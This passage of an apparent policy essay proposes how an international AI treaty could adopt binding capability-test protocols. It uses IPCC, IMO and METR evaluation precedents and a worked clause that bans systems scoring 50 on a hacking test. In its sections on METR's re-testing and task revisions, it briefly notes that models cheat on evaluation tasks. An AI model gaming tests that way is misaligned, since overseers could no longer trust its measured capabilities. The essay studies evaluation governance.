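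OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*) and are restricting access to the research (Ma 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Their reason is easy to accept, since an attacker with the details could use them before banks and governments changed their systems. The companies plan to change their own systems by mid-2027.

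The case still counts against a capability treaty built on open evidence. A foreign government can read that the models found flaws, but it cannot tell how much help the researchers gave, how many attempts the models needed, or whether a rival model could do the same. It would need those facts to place the models above or below a threshold, so it would have to trust two companies and the government that advised them on disclosure.

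Cryptography offers a partial way round this. NIST chose its newer encryption standards through a public competition that ran for years, in which researchers from many countries tried to break the candidates. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the flaws they found do not affect those standards. In cryptography, the testing procedure is public even when a particular attack is temporarily secret. The Canadian institute has suggested a similar approach for AI, publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding hazardous data. But according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members still had not agreed on what to share in February 2026.

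### Which part of the IPCC to copy

Most proposals for an IPCC for AI are based on its assessment reports. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a body to inform governments, and the UN panel summarises research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, proposes a commission modelled on the IPCC to build scientific consensus, and a separate organisation to set standards, with precedents in aviation and nuclear energy. The IPCC's own methodology reports, in which scientists already write methods that treaty parties adopt as rules, are rarely discussed in this debate.

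The omission affects the objections as well as the proposals. Critics who think consensus is too slow are usually thinking of the summaries that governments approve line by line. The Panel accepts a methodology report as a whole, and governments have rarely changed the numbers in disputes over these reports. The *Refinement* still took 31 months from outline to acceptance, so copying this lighter procedure would shorten the delay but not remove it.

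The two kinds of report also need different people. An assessment panel can consist of prominent researchers who meet a few times a year, but a body that writes test methods needs engineers who run the tests, permanent staff to replace test questions as they leak, and software that a small institute can use. The network already has some of this. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing program, Inspect, much as inventory compilers share the IPCC's software.

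A treaty would need a test method to decide whether a particular AI system may be released. For hacking ability, the method would have to specify which computer networks the system is tested on, how many attempts it gets and how the results are marked. An assessment panel's annual reports that AI systems are getting better at breaking into networks would not supply these details, even if every reader agreed with them. The network of institutes is currently the most likely author of such a method, but some of the governments that would have to accept it are not members.

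## A worked example: an AI treaty clause modelled on the climate rules

Suppose governments have set up a body of technical experts that writes and accepts AI test protocols, as the IPCC does for emissions methods, and a meeting of the parties that makes decisions, as the CMA does. The governments still have to agree on how a new protocol becomes binding. The clause below is invented, but points 2 and 3 follow the pattern of paragraph 20 of the Paris reporting rules.

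> 1. No Party shall allow a developer under its jurisdiction to offer the public an AI system that scores 50 or more.
> 2. To determine the score, each Party shall use version 1 of the Test Protocol, and shall use any subsequent version that the Meeting of the Parties agrees upon.
> 3. Each Party is encouraged to publish results under any newer version that the Technical Body has accepted.

The score is the percentage of an agreed set of protected test networks that the system breaks into without human help. The word "offer" covers systems already on the market, so a model can become illegal after its release.

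Paragraph 22 of the UNFCCC rules lets countries use national methods. The clause leaves out this freedom because it would let a government choose a test that puts its own company's model below 50.

### One model, two scores

A developer releases a model in July 2029. Version 1 of the protocol allows three attempts per network on 100 networks, and the model breaks into 40 of them. On 1 January 2030 the technical body accepts version 2, which allows 100 attempts per network and provides better tools. The model now breaks into 60 of the same networks.

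What happens next depends on the adoption rule in the second half of point 2. The table compares that rule with three alternatives.

| Adoption rule | Who can block version 2 | When version 2 binds | Is the model in breach? | Has the prohibition changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus decision | Any determined government | On the day of a decision, if one ever comes | Not before the decision | Not before the decision, then for all models |
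| Voluntary at once, binding after two years | Nobody, unless all agree to postpone | 1 January 2032 | From 2032, or earlier if its government chooses version 2 | Country by country at first, then everywhere |
| Automatic after a year unless parties object | More than a third of the parties | 1 January 2031 | From 2031 | Yes, even for parties that objected |
| At once, for new models only | Nobody | 1 January 2030 | Never | Only for models released later |

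### Consensus

Under the clause as drafted, the government of the developer's country can keep the model legal by withholding its agreement. Other governments can publish the score of 60 under point 3. The public would then know that the model can break into more than half of the networks, but the developer could still sell it. The publicity might discourage some customers but attract others who want that ability.

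If the parties do agree on version 2, the model would be in breach from that day, so the decision would have to give the developer time to withdraw it.

### Voluntary first, binding later

The clause would read, "Each Party may use a new version as soon as the Technical Body accepts it, and shall use it from two years after that date." Unlike the Glasgow decision on the 2019 *Refinement*, this wording sets a date for the duty to begin. Governments that dislike version 2 would then need everyone's agreement to postpone the duty to use it, so a deadlock would no longer help them.

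The voluntary period would probably achieve less than it does for emissions. A country that adopts a better inventory method early gets a more accurate inventory. But few governments with an AI industry would adopt version 2 early, because they would have to ban their own companies' models while rivals still using version 1 let identical models stay on sale.

### Automatic unless enough parties object

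The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, uses a rule of this kind, called tacit acceptance. Amendments to its early treaties needed explicit acceptance, usually by two-thirds of the member states, which caused long delays. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, governments now accept certain technical amendments by not objecting. The text on the legal database i-law gives them two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if two-thirds of the governments voting choose it. The amendment fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

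The AI version could read: "A new version binds all Parties twelve months after the Technical Body accepts it, unless more than one third of the Parties object within that time." In a treaty with 150 parties, 51 would have to object, so a government that wanted to block a new version to protect its developer's model would need 50 others to object too.

The tonnage condition is riskier to copy. If the AI treaty counted computing power instead of shipping tonnage, a country with half the world's AI chips could block every new protocol by itself. But without such a condition, the countries with the most advanced AI companies might refuse to join.

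Tacit acceptance also doesn't help if governments can stop an amendment before the period for objections begins. This happened to the IMO's net-zero framework, which would set a fuel standard and a price on emissions from ships. Countries agreed on the framework in 2025, but a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its formal adoption later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). In December 2026 the member states approved a weaker text and postponed adoption again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries supported the core design but a handful prevented progress. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations now dispute whether the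 existing treaty allows mandatory payments.

The AI clause avoids this obstacle by starting the twelve months when the technical body accepts a protocol, with no political vote in between. But governments would then put more pressure on the technical body, as they probably would on the IPCC if its methods became binding automatically.

### New models only

Under an earlier text of the sea-safety treaty (scan from the National Library of New Zealand), an amendment about a ship's structure applies only to ships whose keels are laid after it takes effect, so an owner does not have to rebuild a ship that was lawful when construction began. The AI equivalent could read: "A new version applies at once to every system that a developer first offers to the public after the Technical Body accepts it."

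The 2029 model stays legal under this rule, but a competitor that finishes an equally capable model in February 2030 cannot release it. Developers would also hurry to release models before a new protocol arrived. They could keep improving an old model through updates, so the treaty would have to define how much a model can change before it counts as new. A model has no obvious start date like the day a ship's keel is laid.

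Exempting older models does less harm when companies retire them after a year or two. It does more harm if the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because people can then keep using the model for as long as they like.

A combination seems better than any single rule. Version 2 could apply at once to new models and, after twelve months, to models already on the market, unless more than a third of the parties object. The 2029 model would then be legal throughout 2030 and in breach from January 2031. New competing models would face the stricter test immediately, but the 2029 model's advantage would last only a year.

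### Whether the prohibition itself has changed

Point 1 of the clause does not change with version 2 and still forbids systems that score 50 or more. But if version 2 raises every score by half, as it does for this model, a system that scored 34 under version 1 scores 51 and becomes illegal.

Governments could disagree about whether this is a change. If the threshold of 50 represents the actual ability to break into half of the networks, the model had that ability all along and version 2 corrected the measurement. If it represents the bargain governments struck when they knew only version 1, the ban has become stricter without a new negotiation.

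The parties could preserve the bargain by raising the threshold to 75 when they adopt version 2, so that the model, at 60, stays legal. But they would then permit a system that can break into more than half of the networks, which is what they set out to forbid. It is therefore more sensible to treat the threshold as standing for a real ability, and the year's notice in the combined rule protects developers from sudden changes. Kyoto's negotiators had a better reason to freeze their methods, because each country's allowance was a share of an overall limit and a new method could have shifted the burden between countries.

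### Re-testing earlier models

Recalculation here means retesting earlier models under each new protocol, as Epoch AI did when it changed its scaffolding. Without this, a 2030 successor that scores 60 would seem 20 points better than the 2029 model, although both score 60 under version 2.

METR (2026) similarly re-estimated its time horizons in January 2026, after increasing its set of mostly software tasks from 170 to 228 and moving to AISI's Inspect program. METR's horizons resemble AISI's but use a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 80 per cent.

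| Model | Horizon with old tasks (minutes) | Horizon with new tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single factor converts old results into new ones. If a treaty had set a limit of 50 minutes under the old tasks, the new limit would be 78 minutes using GPT-5's change, but 21 minutes using the GPT-4 version's. Some of this difference is random, because the estimates are uncertain. Under the old tasks, for example, GPT-5's horizon could have been anywhere from 68 to 281 minutes. METR also thinks that the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty, so the quantity it measures has changed a little too. Re-testing can therefore make a trend consistent again, but governments can't use it to work out what the old threshold should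 become.

Another difficulty is that old models disappear. METR re-tested only 14 of 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software connecting them to tools, and others were too weak when released to affect the trend. For the oldest models, METR joined the earlier estimates to the new ones, much as inventory compilers bridge gaps in old data. The Paris rules require countries to report how they archive their data. An AI treaty would need to go further and require developers to keep a working copy of every model they have tested.

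Re-testing also takes time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, including about a thousand runs and human checks for cheating. At that speed, a single team testing 14 models one after another would need 14 to 28 weeks.

The comparison with cows fails most clearly when the measurement method improves. A cow emits the same amount of methane whichever factor the compiler uses. But when evaluators discover a better way to prompt a model or equip it with tools, attackers can use that method too, so the model becomes more dangerous. The score of 40 may have been a fair estimate of what anyone could do with the model in 2029. A treaty should therefore use the new score to decide whether the model may stay on sale, but not to punish the developer for releasing it.

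### The climate timetable and the growth of AI ability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses METR's estimate that the longest time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 107 to 161 days). If that pace continues, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/131) over a delay of *d* days.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in the time horizon |
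|---|---|---|
| 12 months to object | 2.8 | 7 times |
| Two years before version 2 becomes binding | 5.6 | 48 times |
| 31 months to write the 2019 *Refinement* | 7.2 | About 150 times |
| Nine years until the 2006 Guidelines bound Annex I Parties | 25 | About 36 million times |

The *Refinement* took 31 months to write. If a protocol took as long, AI systems that could manage one-hour tasks at the start would manage tasks of nearly four working weeks by the end. The confidence interval gives growth of between about 60 and 450 times over that period. The last row is useless as a forecast, since nobody can extrapolate this trend for nine years, but it rules out the slower climate timetable.

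A much stronger model would probably score above 50 even under version 1, so the old protocol would still catch it, but late. In AISI's tests of recent models, a larger token budget multiplied the time horizon by six or seven. At METR's rate of doubling, an increase of that size takes about a year. A protocol with too small a budget could therefore let companies release models for about a year after the models had passed the level that governments meant to forbid. The one-year figure is rough because AISI measured hacking tasks and used a stricter success rate.

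The growth rate of time horizons is also better known than their level at any moment. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A threshold depends on the level, and an error of that size equals about 157 days of progress, so a ban could take effect five months too early or too late.

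### Four additions to the clause

The clause would need at least these additions to work at the speed of AI development:

> 4. The Technical Body may issue an interim protocol, which applies at once to systems that developers have not yet released. It lapses after six months unless the Technical Body accepts it as a new version.
> 5. If a Party reports an error in a protocol or a score, three experts who neither wrote the protocol nor ran the test shall decide within 30 days whether to correct it.
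> 6. If the Meeting of the Parties does not agree on a budget, each Party shall pay the same contribution as in the previous year.
> 7. The Technical Body shall keep hazardous test material in a confidential annex. Inspectors not chosen by the developer or its government shall examine the annex and state publicly whether any conclusion depends on it.

An interim protocol is necessary because a test can become unreliable while its replacement is still going through acceptance. METR released its larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) described the abilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. The six-month limit on interim protocols stops the technical body from using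 them to avoid the normal procedure.

The error procedure has to be quick because errors in AI tests are common and can determine whether a model is legal. When METR enlarged its set of tasks, it also removed 15 old ones and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, models could cheat on them, or the scoring was wrong. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had affected its published horizons. Under the IPCC's error protocol, the original authors can block a correction, which would be unacceptable when a company's product depends on the result.

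Governments would argue over what counts as an error. The evaluators followed version 1 correctly, so the rise from 40 to 60 is not an error, and version 2 has to go through the adoption rule. But if a software fault had stopped half of the model's attempts under version 1, the experts could correct the score and the ban would apply immediately. The developer's government would prefer to attribute any increase to new knowledge and a rival government to an error, so the three experts must be independent of both.

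Protected funding would stop governments from using a budget dispute to halt the tests without arguing against them. The Paris reporting decision makes the secretariat's work "subject to the availability of financial resources", and the IPCC came close to having no budget for 2027. Point 6 would keep the technical body running through a similar deadlock, but it cannot make a government pay. Last year's money may also be too little if the next protocol needs many more tokens, so the parties would need a reserve fund as well.

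Countries may leave detail out of an emissions inventory to protect business and military information. Much more would be kept secret under point 7, so outsiders would need another reason to trust the score.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a working example of such a check. METR saw confidential evidence while studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, with a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

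A reader of that assessment knows how much of it depends on secret evidence but cannot judge that evidence. That may be enough for a voluntary report, but a rival government would want more from a treaty, because the secret evidence could decide whether a company may sell its product. The inspectors should therefore come from several countries, including at least one rival of the developer's government, and be able to run the test again on the same model. The developer's government would have to let foreign experts see how the model breaks into protected networks, and it may well refuse.
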